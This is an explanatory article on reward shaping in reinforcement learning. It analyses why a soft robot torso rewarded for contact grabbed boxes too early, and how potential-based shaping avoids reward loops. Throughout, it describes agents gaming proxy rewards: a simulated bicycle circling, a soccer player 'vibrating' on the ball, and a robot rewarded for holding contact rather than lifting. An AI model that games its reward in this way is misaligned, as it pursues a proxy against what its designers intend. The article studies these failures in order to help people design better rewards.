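# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: premature grasping and other unintended behaviours, and whether guided rewards avoid them

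## How reward shaping works and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step. In many tasks the natural reward comes only at the end, such as when a box is off the ground or a peg is in its hole, and an agent that starts by moving at random may never get that far. So designers often add smaller rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. It can make learning much faster, but the agent may also learn to collect the small rewards at the expense of the goal.

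In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025) trained a soft-armed robot to lift boxes. When rewarded for approach, contact and height, the robot often grasped too early and tipped the box over. When rewarded for staying near a simple example motion, it learned to lift the box. Whether such guidance reduces the designer's work overall depends on what goes wrong in ordinary shaping.

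### Agents, policies and returns

Training consists of many attempts, called episodes. The state at each step of an episode is the information about the robot and its surroundings that is relevant to what happens next. The agent responds with an action, which it chooses using its policy, a learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a mobile robot that must stop at a docking station. Its state is its distance from the station and its speed, its action is an acceleration, and its reward at each step is a penalty that grows with distance, speed and effort.

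The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards weighted less. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. Lee points out that choosing γ is part of choosing the objective. Changing γ can change which policy is best.

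Johnson and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.995, with 20 decisions a second and episodes of up to 1,200 steps. At that discount factor, a reward of 0.1 at every step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.995) = 20 if it continues for ever, and only slightly less if it stops after 1,200 steps. A single reward of 10 that arrives after 400 steps, or 20 seconds, is worth 10 × 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.35, at the start of the episode. Small rewards at every step can therefore outweigh a single bonus a hundred times larger than each of them. If success ends the episode, the agent also loses the small rewards it would have received in the remaining steps.

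### Sparse and dense rewards

An agent receives a sparse reward only when the task succeeds or fails, and a dense reward at most or all steps, for signs of progress. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) uses both kinds of reward for the same simulated robot tasks. For a humanoid that must get up from the floor, the sparse reward is 1 when its centre of mass is more than 0.5 units high and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward is the height itself. For an arm that pushes a block, the sparse reward is 1 if the block ends within 0.05 units of its target, and the dense reward rises as the distance shrinks.

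A sparse reward stays close to what the designer wants, but the agent may never receive it. To lift a box from the floor, the soft robot must lower its torso, bring an arm to each side of the box, squeeze and rise, in that order. Its policy chooses 13 numbers twenty times a second, and random choices almost never produce a lift. When every attempt scores the same, the agent has nothing to learn from.

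How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid while seeing only the squares near them. When the obstacle was a wall with one gap, all ten training runs with the larger of two fields of view learned the task from the sparse reward alone. Average final success fell to 76% when the obstacle was a line of lava with one gap. Deaths in the lava were common only at the start of training. Later failures were mostly episodes that ran out of time, and in 88% of those the agent had not crossed the line because it had not found the gap.

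Dense reward terms are meant to guide the agent toward success. For lifting a box, the obvious terms reward approaching the box, touching it and raising it. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A simulator can easily count contacts, but a secure hold is much harder to define, and a robot can touch a box in many places without being able to lift it.

### How training works, and why results need several seeds

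The soft robot learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lee describes as often a practical default for robots in simulation. PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy, with some randomness in the actions, for a batch of episodes. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state. Actions that led to a higher return than the critic estimated become more probable, and the others become less so. PPO limits the incentive for large changes in any one update, then discards the batch and collects a new one.

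Two features of PPO matter for shaping. First, the gradient gives only a local direction of improvement, so PPO can settle on a mediocre policy. Second, each batch contains only what the current policy does, so PPO cannot reinforce a behaviour that never occurs.

Chance strongly affects the outcome of training. Each run begins from a seed, the starting number for its randomness, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured this effect over eight simulated environments. The 95% confidence interval around the average final score extended about 90% of that average to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. A comparison of two reward functions on two or three seeds each is therefore weak evidence unless the gap between their scores is very large.

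### Three ways for shaping to fail

A shaped reward can fail because it has a *misplaced optimum*, meaning that the policy that gets the most reward is not the one the designer intended. Khabibullaev and Dandekar built such a reward as a control. Their agent received a bonus for every step nearer the goal and nothing for steps away from it. It could therefore collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again. With γ set to 0.99, pacing like this for ever is worth up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal is worth little more than 1, even with the last progress bonus, and ends the episode. So an agent one square from the goal does better to keep pacing. Although PPO optimised this reward as it should, all 20 runs failed to learn the task, and the final policies went round in loops in nearly every test episode.

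Learning can also *stall* at a worse policy, even when shaping leaves the intended policy as the best one. In *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach for a peg, grasp it, lift it, carry it to a socket and insert it, with reward terms for each stage. Over five seeds, PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift. Then the return stopped rising, and the insertion reward stayed at zero to the end of training.

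Their explanation is that once every attempt ends in the same partial success, the returns are all similar and no action stands out as better. The policy also becomes less random, which makes an accidental insertion even rarer. Some runs stalled as early as the grasp, because the penalty for knocking the peg over discouraged the arm from approaching it. Minelli and colleagues then changed the algorithm to compare each action with alternatives from the same state and to keep its actions from becoming too uniform. The new version left the plateau after roughly 650 training iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return. The reward was unchanged, so a policy with a higher return had been available from the start.

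Distance rewards cause a simpler kind of stall. If the way to the goal leads round a wall, the agent must first move away from the goal. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed in *Keeping Your Distance* how a policy that maximises closeness gets stuck on the near side of the obstacle. Measuring distance along the open path removes that trap but doesn't prevent every stall. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this measure in potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It helped considerably in the lava task. In the wall task with the smaller field of view, however, 3 of 10 runs never learned, for reasons still unknown, while every run with the sparse reward did.

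The remaining failure is a *conflict between terms*. A shaped reward is usually a sum, and a policy change that improves one term may worsen another. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, found that as designers add terms, PPO becomes prone to settling on a policy that satisfies only one of them. Their remedy computes a separate update for each term and removes the parts that clash, giving the task priority over terms for smoothness or economy. Over 13 standard robot tasks it improved results by an average of only 4.6%, but by more where the clashes were stronger, so conflict seems to do serious harm only in some tasks.

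When each stage of a task has its own reward term, both the relative size of the terms and the switch between them can cause problems. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) reports that when a robot had to reach four points in turn, the rewards from the early stages grew large enough to dominate the training updates, which made the later rewards hard to tune. An abrupt switch from one stage's reward to the next can also destabilise training, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Stage Incentive Mechanism of Dense Reward* (2020) proposes blending the two gradually.

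The reward can also switch stages at the wrong time. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "stage leakage", in which the reward moves on to the next stage before the robot has a secure grasp. Rewarding only the transitions, with no rewards within stages, was not a good solution because learning began late and varied widely.

When reward terms conflict or switch on suddenly, small random differences early in training can determine which term the policy learns to maximize, so runs with different seeds can learn different behaviours. But a wide spread in results does not by itself prove that terms conflict. In the wall task, the reward had only one shaping term, yet seven runs reached at least 94% success and three had 0%.

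A more useful check is to compare the shaped reward the agent earned with what the intended behaviour would earn, scored by hand or with a scripted controller. If the agent earned more, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and a stronger learning algorithm will only exploit it more thoroughly. If the agent earned less, it has failed to learn the higher-scoring behaviour, and better exploration may help.

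### Reward hacking

An agent's success at the wrong thing is usually called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. They call a proxy hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

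Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never reverses the owner's ranking this way.

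Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards assigns every policy the same value. Almost any practical shaped reward is therefore hackable in principle, but experiments are needed to show whether training will find the bad behaviour. Typically, both rewards rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

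*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, as a policy trained on the proxy earning less true reward than some reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. Under this definition, an arm that lifts the peg but never inserts it is not reward hacking if it does at least as well as the reference. Johnson and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a learning algorithm's tendency to fall into undesirable local minima, which includes stalls. The narrower definition is more useful to a designer because a stall and a misplaced optimum need different fixes. It does not require the agent to have found the best policy under the proxy, and Skalse and colleagues note that in many known cases the agent has not.

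### Three places to put what the designer knows

Someone who designs a lifting robot already knows roughly how it should lift a box. It should get close, put an arm on each side, and only then squeeze and rise. The designer can put this knowledge into the reward as separate terms for approach, contact and height, but then has to choose how large each term is and when it applies. These choices specify the order of the movements only indirectly.

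Shaping can also use an example motion. The designer records or sketches a movement and adds a guided reward for staying close to it. Johnson and colleagues did this with a motion primitive, a short predefined movement. A guided reward is still a shaping term, and it can reward the wrong behaviour if the example is poor or the reward is weighted too heavily. But a single example motion specifies the order and timing that separate reward terms leave out.

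A designer can also build the knowledge into the set of actions. Lee suggests letting a policy choose among motion primitives, or make limited corrections to a conventional controller's commands, instead of issuing unrestricted low-level commands. If closing both arms round the box is a single action, even random choices may occasionally produce a lift, so a sparse reward may be enough. However, the policy can do only what its actions allow, so if none of the primitives suits a tall, narrow box, no reward function will make the robot lift it.

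## A soft robot torso rewarded for contact grasped too early

### The robot and its task

Baloo, the robot that Johnson and colleagues trained, has two soft arms on a torso that moves along a vertical track, and it picks up large objects by wrapping both arms round them. Johnson, Clawson and Killpack (2024) describe the hardware in *Baloo*. Each arm is 1.1 m long, has three flexible joints and can lift 19.3 kg. Four accordion-like air chambers surround each joint, and a difference in pressure between opposite chambers bends the joint.

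Soft arms yield on contact but are hard to keep still. When the engineers pulled one of the small joints aside and let go, it swung about eight times a second, and each swing was less than 1% smaller than the one before. The lift that carries the torso, by contrast, follows smooth planned movements and, for safety, travels much more slowly than the arms.

Johnson, Clawson and Killpack tested the robot with a fixed routine, without any learning. The torso moved to the height of the object's centre and stopped. The engineers then placed the object between the arms, the arms closed along a preset sequence of pressures, and the torso rose. In 30 trials with a car tyre, an office chair, a ladder, a duffel bag, a kayak and a large box, every object left the floor, though the ladder slipped a little in two of its five trials. The routine used only the height of the object's centre and had no feedback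 about contact. So a crude hug is enough if the arms close at the right moment, which the engineers had fixed in advance by making the arms wait until the torso stopped.

In the learning task, the robot has to find the timing itself. Each simulated episode begins with a box on the floor in front of the robot. There are 1,000 training boxes, which weigh 0.5 to 10 kg and measure 0.2 to 0.6 m in width and depth and 0.5 to 1.25 m in height. The starting position varies by up to 10 cm either way, and the box may be turned up to 60° to either side. The policy receives 93 numbers, including the size, position and tilt of the box, the height of the lift, and the angles and air pressures of the joints, but no touch data. Its 13 outputs are a height for the lift and six pressure differences for each arm.

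An episode lasts at most 60 seconds. If the robot raises the box 0.5 m above its starting height, it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. If the box tilts more than 80° from vertical, the robot receives −2 and the episode also ends. Johnson and colleagues count an episode that runs out of time as a slip, because the box has usually slid out of reach without falling over. A slip has no reward or penalty of its own.

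Some of these boxes fall over easily. A uniform box 1.25 m tall and 0.2 m wide topples once it leans more than about 9°. If it weighs 5 kg, a sideways push of about 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a litre of water) at a height of 1 m will start it tipping.

### The shaped reward

For their comparison with the guided reward, Johnson and colleagues added three dense terms to the sparse rewards. At every step the robot receives the sum of:

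- an approach term, 0.1 × exp(−4d²), where d is the distance in metres between the robot's chest and the box
- a grasp term, 0.1 × N, where N is the number of contacts, as long as the vertical distance between chest and box is under 0.35 m (otherwise 0)
- a height term, equal to the number of metres the box has risen above its starting height (never below 0).

They based these terms on earlier work that used shaped rewards for tasks with several steps, and they call the result a natural baseline. That seems fair, since the terms match the stages of a lift and the condition on the grasp term is presumably there to make the robot lower its torso before it grabs.

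However, the condition depends only on the vertical offset. It does not account for how far in front of the chest the box is, whether the arms are on opposite sides of it, or which part of an arm is touching it. One arm leaning on a top corner of the box can earn as much per contact as a firm hug. The condition also takes effect early, when the chest may still be 35 cm above the centre of the box.

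The torso moves only up and down, so the robot can bring the box nearer only by dragging it with its arms. That is some reason to ignore the horizontal distance, but the approach term uses the full distance and so rewards dragging. Pulling a tall box by its upper half can easily knock it over.

The sizes of the terms also matter. The approach term is worth at most 0.1 per step, falling to 0.037 at a distance of half a metre and 0.002 at one metre. When the chest has just come within 35 cm of the box's height, finishing the descent would add at most 0.04 per step, while a single contact adds 0.1 immediately. The robot can touch the box while descending, and because the arms are fast and the lift is slow, contact can come long before the torso arrives.

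### What the robot learned

Johnson and colleagues trained ten policies with the shaped reward, each from a different seed. The average reward kept rising throughout training, but the success rate peaked at about 30 million steps. That is about 17 days of robot time, though the simulator got through it in under an hour. With the guided reward, the same robot had largely solved the task after half as many steps.

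The average episode length also fell quickly because the robot grasped too early. It closed its arms before it was near enough to hold the box, and the box often tipped over, which ended the episode. With a good policy, shorter episodes would mean faster lifts. The robot's torso stayed upright because it stands on a rigid frame. The instability that Johnson and colleagues describe in this comparison was in the training, which varied far more between runs than it did with the guided reward.

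A rising reward alongside a flat success rate is a warning sign, and a designer who watched only the reward curve would have thought training was going well. It is less clear how the reward rose while episodes got shorter. The robot may have learned to make more contacts before the box fell. Or the ten runs may have diverged, with the robot tipping the box early in some and holding it for a long time without finishing the lift in others. An average over the ten runs could hide either pattern. Johnson and colleagues break down the results into lifts, tips and slips for the guided policy, but not for the shaped runs.

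With ten seeds for each reward, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison covers only one shaped reward. Johnson and colleagues had tried other reward terms, including ones for stability and safety, but found them hard to get working and do not report results for them. They also list a single set of training settings, which they found by trial, and do not say which reward they used to find them. If they tuned the settings on the guided reward, the shaped reward was at a disadvantage.

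### How much a contact was worth

Johnson and colleagues do not compare their rewards over a whole episode, but the comparison can be calculated from their numbers. One contact with the box, if never released, earns 0.1 at every step. With their discount factor, this adds up to about 20, twice the success bonus of 10, and success would end the contact reward.

The table compares several things the robot might do from the moment it first touches the box. It leaves out the approach term and includes the height term only in the last row.

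| Behaviour | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| One contact for 1 second, then the box tips over | 0.1 |
| Four contacts for 1 second, then the box tips over | 5.8 |
| Lift completed at once | 10 |
| One contact held indefinitely | 20 |
| Four contacts held indefinitely | 80 |
| Four contacts held indefinitely, with the box 0.4 m up | 160 |

A real lift takes several seconds and earns contact and height rewards on the way, so its return would be higher than 10. But those rewards don't encourage the robot to finish the lift. With four contacts and the box just short of 0.5 m, the dense terms can come to nearly 1 per step, so the robot can earn nearly 200 by staying there. The bonus for finishing would have to be about that large to make finishing the better choice.

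The time limit makes little difference. The policy can't observe how much time is left, so Johnson and colleagues treat running out of time as an interruption of the episode rather than its true end. Learning algorithms usually handle an interruption by adding the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With this estimate added, holding on keeps its full value up to the last step.

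*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had described this kind of trap for agents that learn from expert examples. In the method it studied, a neural network scores how closely each action resembles an expert's, and the agent receives the score as its reward. One common version of the score is always positive, so the agent can earn more by looping near the expert's path than by completing the task. In the paper's smallest example, the expert takes one step to a middle state and a second step to the goal. An agent can go back once, repeat the first step and collect its reward again. At a discount factor of 0.99, this detour earns more total reward unless the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the second's, and in the example it is more than 60%.

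So the shaped reward had a misplaced optimum. The best policy under it would get a secure grip, raise the box almost half a metre and hold it there, but Baloo didn't learn to do this. Tipping the box loses the robot 2 points and, much more importantly, everything it could have earned by continuing to hold the box. If waiting for the lift delayed the first contact by 5 seconds, four secure contacts held from then on would still be worth about 48 points at the time of the decision, against 5.8 for grabbing at once and tipping the box a second later. Training therefore seems to have stalled at premature grasping before reaching the best policy.

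Learning could get stuck there. For a robot that has not yet learned anything useful, grabbing early is an improvement. The reward from one contact makes up for the tipping penalty after about 1 second, and the reward from four contacts does so after a quarter of a second. To improve further, the robot has to close its arms later, which immediately reduces its contact reward and helps only if the later grasp holds. PPO follows only the local direction of improvement, so it may never get past the stage where waiting only reduces reward. These steps are an inference from the reward, and Johnson and colleagues do not spell them out.

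Better exploration would solve the stall, but a better learning algorithm might still have produced a robot that grasped the box securely and then never finished the lift.

A penalty for every step may discourage waiting, but it can also give the agent a reason to end the episode as soon as possible, even by failing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* describes this problem too, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias. Baloo's task has two endings, one of which is tipping the box, for a reward of −2. If the penalty were more than 0.01 per step and the robot had not yet learned to earn any reward, tipping the box immediately would be better than waiting indefinitely.

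These sums are uncertain, partly because Johnson and colleagues do not explain how they count contacts. MuJoCo, the physics simulator they used, reports individual contact points, and one flat surface pressed against another can produce several. The simulated arms also consist of many rigid pieces, with five discs in each joint, so a good hug might create a dozen contacts or more. Twelve contacts held indefinitely would be worth 240. If Johnson and colleagues counted only the arms touching the box, the maximum would be 40. Even one contact is worth more than the bonus, so the conclusion holds either way.

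They also do not say whether they rescaled the rewards during training, as is common with PPO. Multiplying every reward by the same number would not affect the comparison. But some software also caps unusually large rewards when it rescales, which could shrink the success bonus and make finishing even less attractive.

### Why the runs may have varied so much

Johnson and colleagues give three reasons why shaped rewards were hard to use on this robot. The lift moves much more slowly than the arms, learning algorithms tend to settle on poor policies, and the policy has 13 outputs, which leaves a lot to explore. They take the high variance as a sign of unstable training but don't identify a single cause.

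The condition on the grasp term is one possible cause. If four parts of the robot are touching the box, lowering the chest by a millimetre, from just above the 0.35 m limit to just below it, increases the reward from 0 to 0.4 per step, which is four times the approach term's maximum. The critic has to predict returns on both sides of this jump, and while its predictions are poor, PPO will reinforce some actions that brought the chest below the limit only by chance.

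Tipping may make matters worse, because the same early grasp might knock over a narrow box within a second but hold a wide one for the rest of the episode. By the figures in the table, the return could be about 6 for the narrow box and close to 80 for the wide one. Each episode uses a randomly chosen box, so the same action can appear very good or very bad depending on which boxes are in a batch. The policies in two runs could easily learn different behaviours early on and then keep them. The training settings included no bonus for keeping actions random, although the guided runs apparently used the same settings and did well.

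The robot's body may also add noise to the reward. Johnson, Clawson and Killpack note that the joints are hard to control with air pressure because they are weakly damped. An arm that is still swinging when it reaches the box could touch it, lose contact and touch it again, and the contact reward would change each time. The policy also has no direct measurement of contact, so it has to infer from pressures and joint angles whether the robot is touching the box, while its reward depends on the exact number of contacts.

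These explanations are compatible, and the simulator is fast enough to test each one easily. A designer could replace the sharp height limit with a gradual one, train on a single wide box, or add the number of contacts to the observations, and see which change makes the results of the ten runs more similar.

### Rewards for contact in other robots

Contact is a tempting proxy because a robot can't lift a box without touching it. Many designers have rewarded contact successfully, including some whose work Johnson and colleagues cite as models for their own reward. Those earlier rewards differ from theirs mostly in when they reward contact and how much reward they allow for it.

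In *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation*, Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021) rewarded a simulated arm for touching an object that it had to push, slide or pick up. The force measured by the arm's sensors is added up from the start of each episode. Once the total passes a threshold, 10 newtons in the pushing and picking tasks, the arm receives 0.25 per step until the episode ends, whether or not it keeps touching the object. It receives a further 0.75 at every step when the object is at its target. The touch reward therefore gives the arm no incentive to cling to the object, and it continues after the object reaches the target.

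Over five seeds, the touch reward clearly improved learning in pushing and picking up, the two tasks that the standard method struggled with. It helped least with sliding, where the arm has to swing accurately before a very brief contact. Vulin and colleagues also found that the position of the sensors was crucial, because with badly placed sensors the arm could earn the touch reward by pushing on the table.

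Soft arms can also learn from a contact-based strategy. In *Whole-arm Grasping Strategy for Soft Arms to Capture Space Debris*, Agabiti, Ménager and Falotico (2023) trained a simulated arm modelled on an elephant's trunk. They identified contact points on the object that would make the arm bend and wrap around it. The arm learned to bring its base section close and then wrap the object with its outer section, and the policy worked for objects of various sizes and in various positions. Space debris doesn't stand on a floor, so a clumsy first touch can't tip it over. This difference may partly explain why a similar idea caused problems with Baloo's boxes.

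Some robot hands are trained with almost the same contact count as Baloo. *Reaching, Grasping and Re-grasping* (2020) counts the contact points between hand and object, assuming that more contacts make a more stable grasp. But its reward also penalises contacts on the outer side of the fingers and includes a term for facing the object and enclosing it. Baloo's reward had no equivalent, so a bump from the outside of an arm could count towards a grasp.

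Other designs delay the contact reward. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) gives it only when every fingertip is within 6 cm of its intended contact point, so one finger can't earn it by touching the object while the others are still far away. A similar condition for Baloo would require both arms in position on either side of the box, which is much closer to what a lift needs than a vertical offset of 35 cm.

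*A Support-Enhanced Granular-Jamming Gripper for RL-based Grasping with Continuum Manipulators* (2026) addresses the problem of swinging arms. Its reward for a flexible arm has separate terms for approaching the target, reaching it, slowing down near it and staying there. Rewarding distance alone is insufficient because a flexible arm can pass through the right place while still moving fast. A separate part of the system begins contact and closes the gripper only after the arm has settled. Unlike Baloo's, the approach term rewards the arm for getting closer than it was at the previous step, so an arm that stays near the object earns nothing more from that term.

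A designer can also limit the reward for contact. *HANDFUL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to hold one object while doing something else, rewards the fraction of selected hand parts that are close to the object, so the term can't exceed 1 before weighting. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) bases its reward on how well the contacts resist forces from different directions, compared with the stable grasp at the start of the episode. Each contact's contribution levels off as force increases, so the hand gains nothing by squeezing ever harder.

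For Baloo, better conditions on the contact reward might have prevented many of the early grasps, and a limit would have reduced the advantage of making many contacts, but neither would have made the robot finish the lift. Even if the grasp term were capped at 0.1 per step, holding the box indefinitely would still be worth 20, while success would be worth 10. To remove that advantage, the designer would have to reward the robot for gaining contact but not for keeping it, or make success worth far more.

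## A simulated bicycle rode in circles, and the theorem that explains it

### A bicycle and a soccer player

Rewards that an agent can collect indefinitely caused problems long before Baloo. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. They used Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the return that will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. A beginner that keeps falling over will rarely reach the goal by chance, so a reward given only at the goal would have taught the agent very little.

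Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward whenever it headed for the goal, and no penalty when it headed the other way. In their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 m. They added that their reward function favoured this behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much this reward could favour circling. Suppose the goal is 1,000 m away, and the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with radius r is 2πr long and takes the bicycle 2r closer to the goal, then 2r further away. Circling therefore earns about a third (1/π) as many points per metre as riding straight, whatever the radius. But the straight ride ends after 1,000 m, while the bicycle can keep circling. After about 3.1 km, it has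 earned as many progress points as the whole straight ride offers, and it can continue to earn more. Discounting would reduce the advantage, and a large enough reward at the goal would cancel it.

The reward function did not penalise driving away from the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the bicycle to balance and reach the goal, so the circling came from that particular reward function rather than from the task itself.

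A simulated soccer player is the closest early parallel to Baloo. In the lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) says the player was supposed to score goals, and its designers added a reward for getting the ball. The player learned to "vibrate", touching the ball over and over without trying to score, because the touches together earned more reward than a goal.

Baloo earned points for as long as it kept touching the box, which encouraged it to hold on, while the soccer player earned points each time it made contact. This difference matters if someone tries to fix Baloo's reward by rewarding only new contacts. If an arm could touch the box and let go on alternate steps, at 0.1 per touch, it would earn about 10 over an indefinite episode, as much as the bonus for a completed lift. Real air-driven arms are probably too slow for that, but Baloo's arms swing when disturbed, and each swing against the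 box might count as a new contact.

### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such well-known bugs to the form of the shaping reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle it could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

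γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Moving to a state with a higher score generally pays, and moving back takes the payment away again.

They proved that any policy that is best with this kind of shaping is also best without it, and vice versa. This holds for any function Φ of the state, including a bad one.

The reason becomes clear when the shaping rewards of one episode are added up. Call the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With each reward discounted as usual, the total is

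[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens with s₂, s₃ and every later state. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the first term approaches zero as N grows, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the agent's starting state, so adding it to every policy's return cannot change which policy is best.

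Klassen points out that the shift is the same for all policies, so a policy that is nearly best with shaping is also nearly best without it. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward function that preserves the best policy in every environment. Parr gives the intuition for the case without discounting, where the shaping rewards around any closed loop of states must add up to zero. If some loop adds up to more than zero, the agent may prefer going around it to doing the task, as the bicycle did. If every loop adds up to zero, the total collected on the way from one state to another is the same by every route, much as the height gained on a walk depends only on where it starts and ends. The designer can use this total as the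 score, so the reward is potential-based.

This second result means only that, for any other form of shaping, somebody could construct an environment in which the shaping changes the best policy. A designer who knows the environment may still use a different form safely. For example, if a robot physically cannot repeat a rewarded step, the reward for that step can't cause a loop.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the best policy is the one the designer intended. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy is best under the task reward, even if that reward is mistaken. Baloo's bonus requires only that the box rise half a metre without tilting more than 80°, so a violent jerk that achieves this quickly is a good policy with or without shaping of this kind. A designer who wants gentler movement has to change which policy is best, for example by adding a penalty for effort.

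### A loop with three states

A small example shows the difference in numbers. A track has three places, A, B and C, where A is furthest from the goal and C is next to it. From A the agent can only go to B, and from B only to C. From C it can either step to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or go back to A. The discount factor is 0.99.

A naive shaping reward gives 1 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and nothing for going back. This is a simpler version of the bicycle's reward. An agent that starts at A and goes straight to the goal receives 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 11, or about 12.8. An agent that circles forever receives 1, 1, 0 on every lap. The first lap is worth 1.99 and each later lap is worth 0.99³ times the one before, so the total is 1.99/(1 − 0.99³), or about 67.

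For the potential-based version, let Φ be 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the goal. The shaping rewards are then:

- 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 from A to B
- 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 from B to C
- 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 from C back to A
- 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 from C to the goal.

A lap now earns 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.99² × 2, which is exactly 0, because the penalty for moving back cancels the rewards for moving forward.

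| Behaviour, starting at A | Task reward only | Naive shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.8 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| Circle for ever | 0 | 67.0 | 0 |

The agent loses 2 points on reaching the goal because it has to give back the shaping points it received earlier, but it still comes out well ahead because the goal reward is 10. If the agent started at B instead, going straight to the goal would earn 9.9 without shaping and 8.9 with it, while circling would earn 0 without shaping and −1 with it. Shaping lowers both returns by 1, the score of B, so the gap between them stays the same.

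A designer could also fix the naive reward by increasing the reward for reaching the goal. In this example, the goal reward would have to rise from 10 to more than 65, and that threshold depends on the length of the loop, the size of the step reward and the discount factor. With the potential-based reward, any positive goal reward is enough.

### A contact term in the same form

The same idea can be applied to Baloo's grasp term. What follows is an illustration that nobody has tested on the robot.

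Let Φ be the number of contacts between the robot and the box. Making one contact then adds about 1 point, once, and losing it subtracts 1 point. Holding it subtracts 0.005 points per step, since 0.995 × 1 − 1 = −0.005. Over an indefinite hold, these discounted losses cancel the reward for making the contact. Repeatedly touching and letting go also gains nothing overall, so the soccer player's trick doesn't work.

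The next table compares this term with the original, again leaving out the approach and height terms. It assumes the score is 0 after an episode ends.

| Behaviour from just before first contact | Original grasp term | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| One contact for 1 second, then the box tips over | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Four contacts for 1 second, then the box tips over | 5.8 | −1.8 |
| Lift completed at once | 10 | 10 |
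| One contact held indefinitely | 20 | 0 |
| Four contacts held indefinitely | 80 | 0 |

Grabbing the box and knocking it over now earns less than leaving it alone, and completing the lift earns the most. The height term could take the same form, with a score that rises with the box's height. Holding the box just below half a metre would then earn nothing, so the robot would do better by finishing the lift.

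The small penalty for holding comes from the discount factor in the shaping term, which Parr notes designers sometimes leave out. This often does little harm, but it can make holding on better than finishing the lift. Suppose the simulator counts twelve contacts in a good hug. Without the discount factor, making the contacts earns 12 points and holding them carries no penalty, so an indefinite hold is worth 12. Finishing the lift earns the bonus of 10 but loses the 12 points, which leaves the robot slightly worse off than if it had held on. With the discount factor, an indefinite hold is worth 0, so finishing the lift is better.

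The guarantee holds even if the policy cannot observe the contacts. Baloo has no touch sensors, but the simulator can count the contacts and compute the score, and the terms of the sum cancel regardless of what the policy observes. The critic may still predict the reward poorly, because the reward depends on contacts it cannot observe.

### What happens at the end of an episode

The proof relied on γᴺΦ(s_N), the leftover score of the last state, shrinking to zero. In an episode that stops after a few hundred steps, this term may still be far from zero, and the agent can influence it through how the episode ends.

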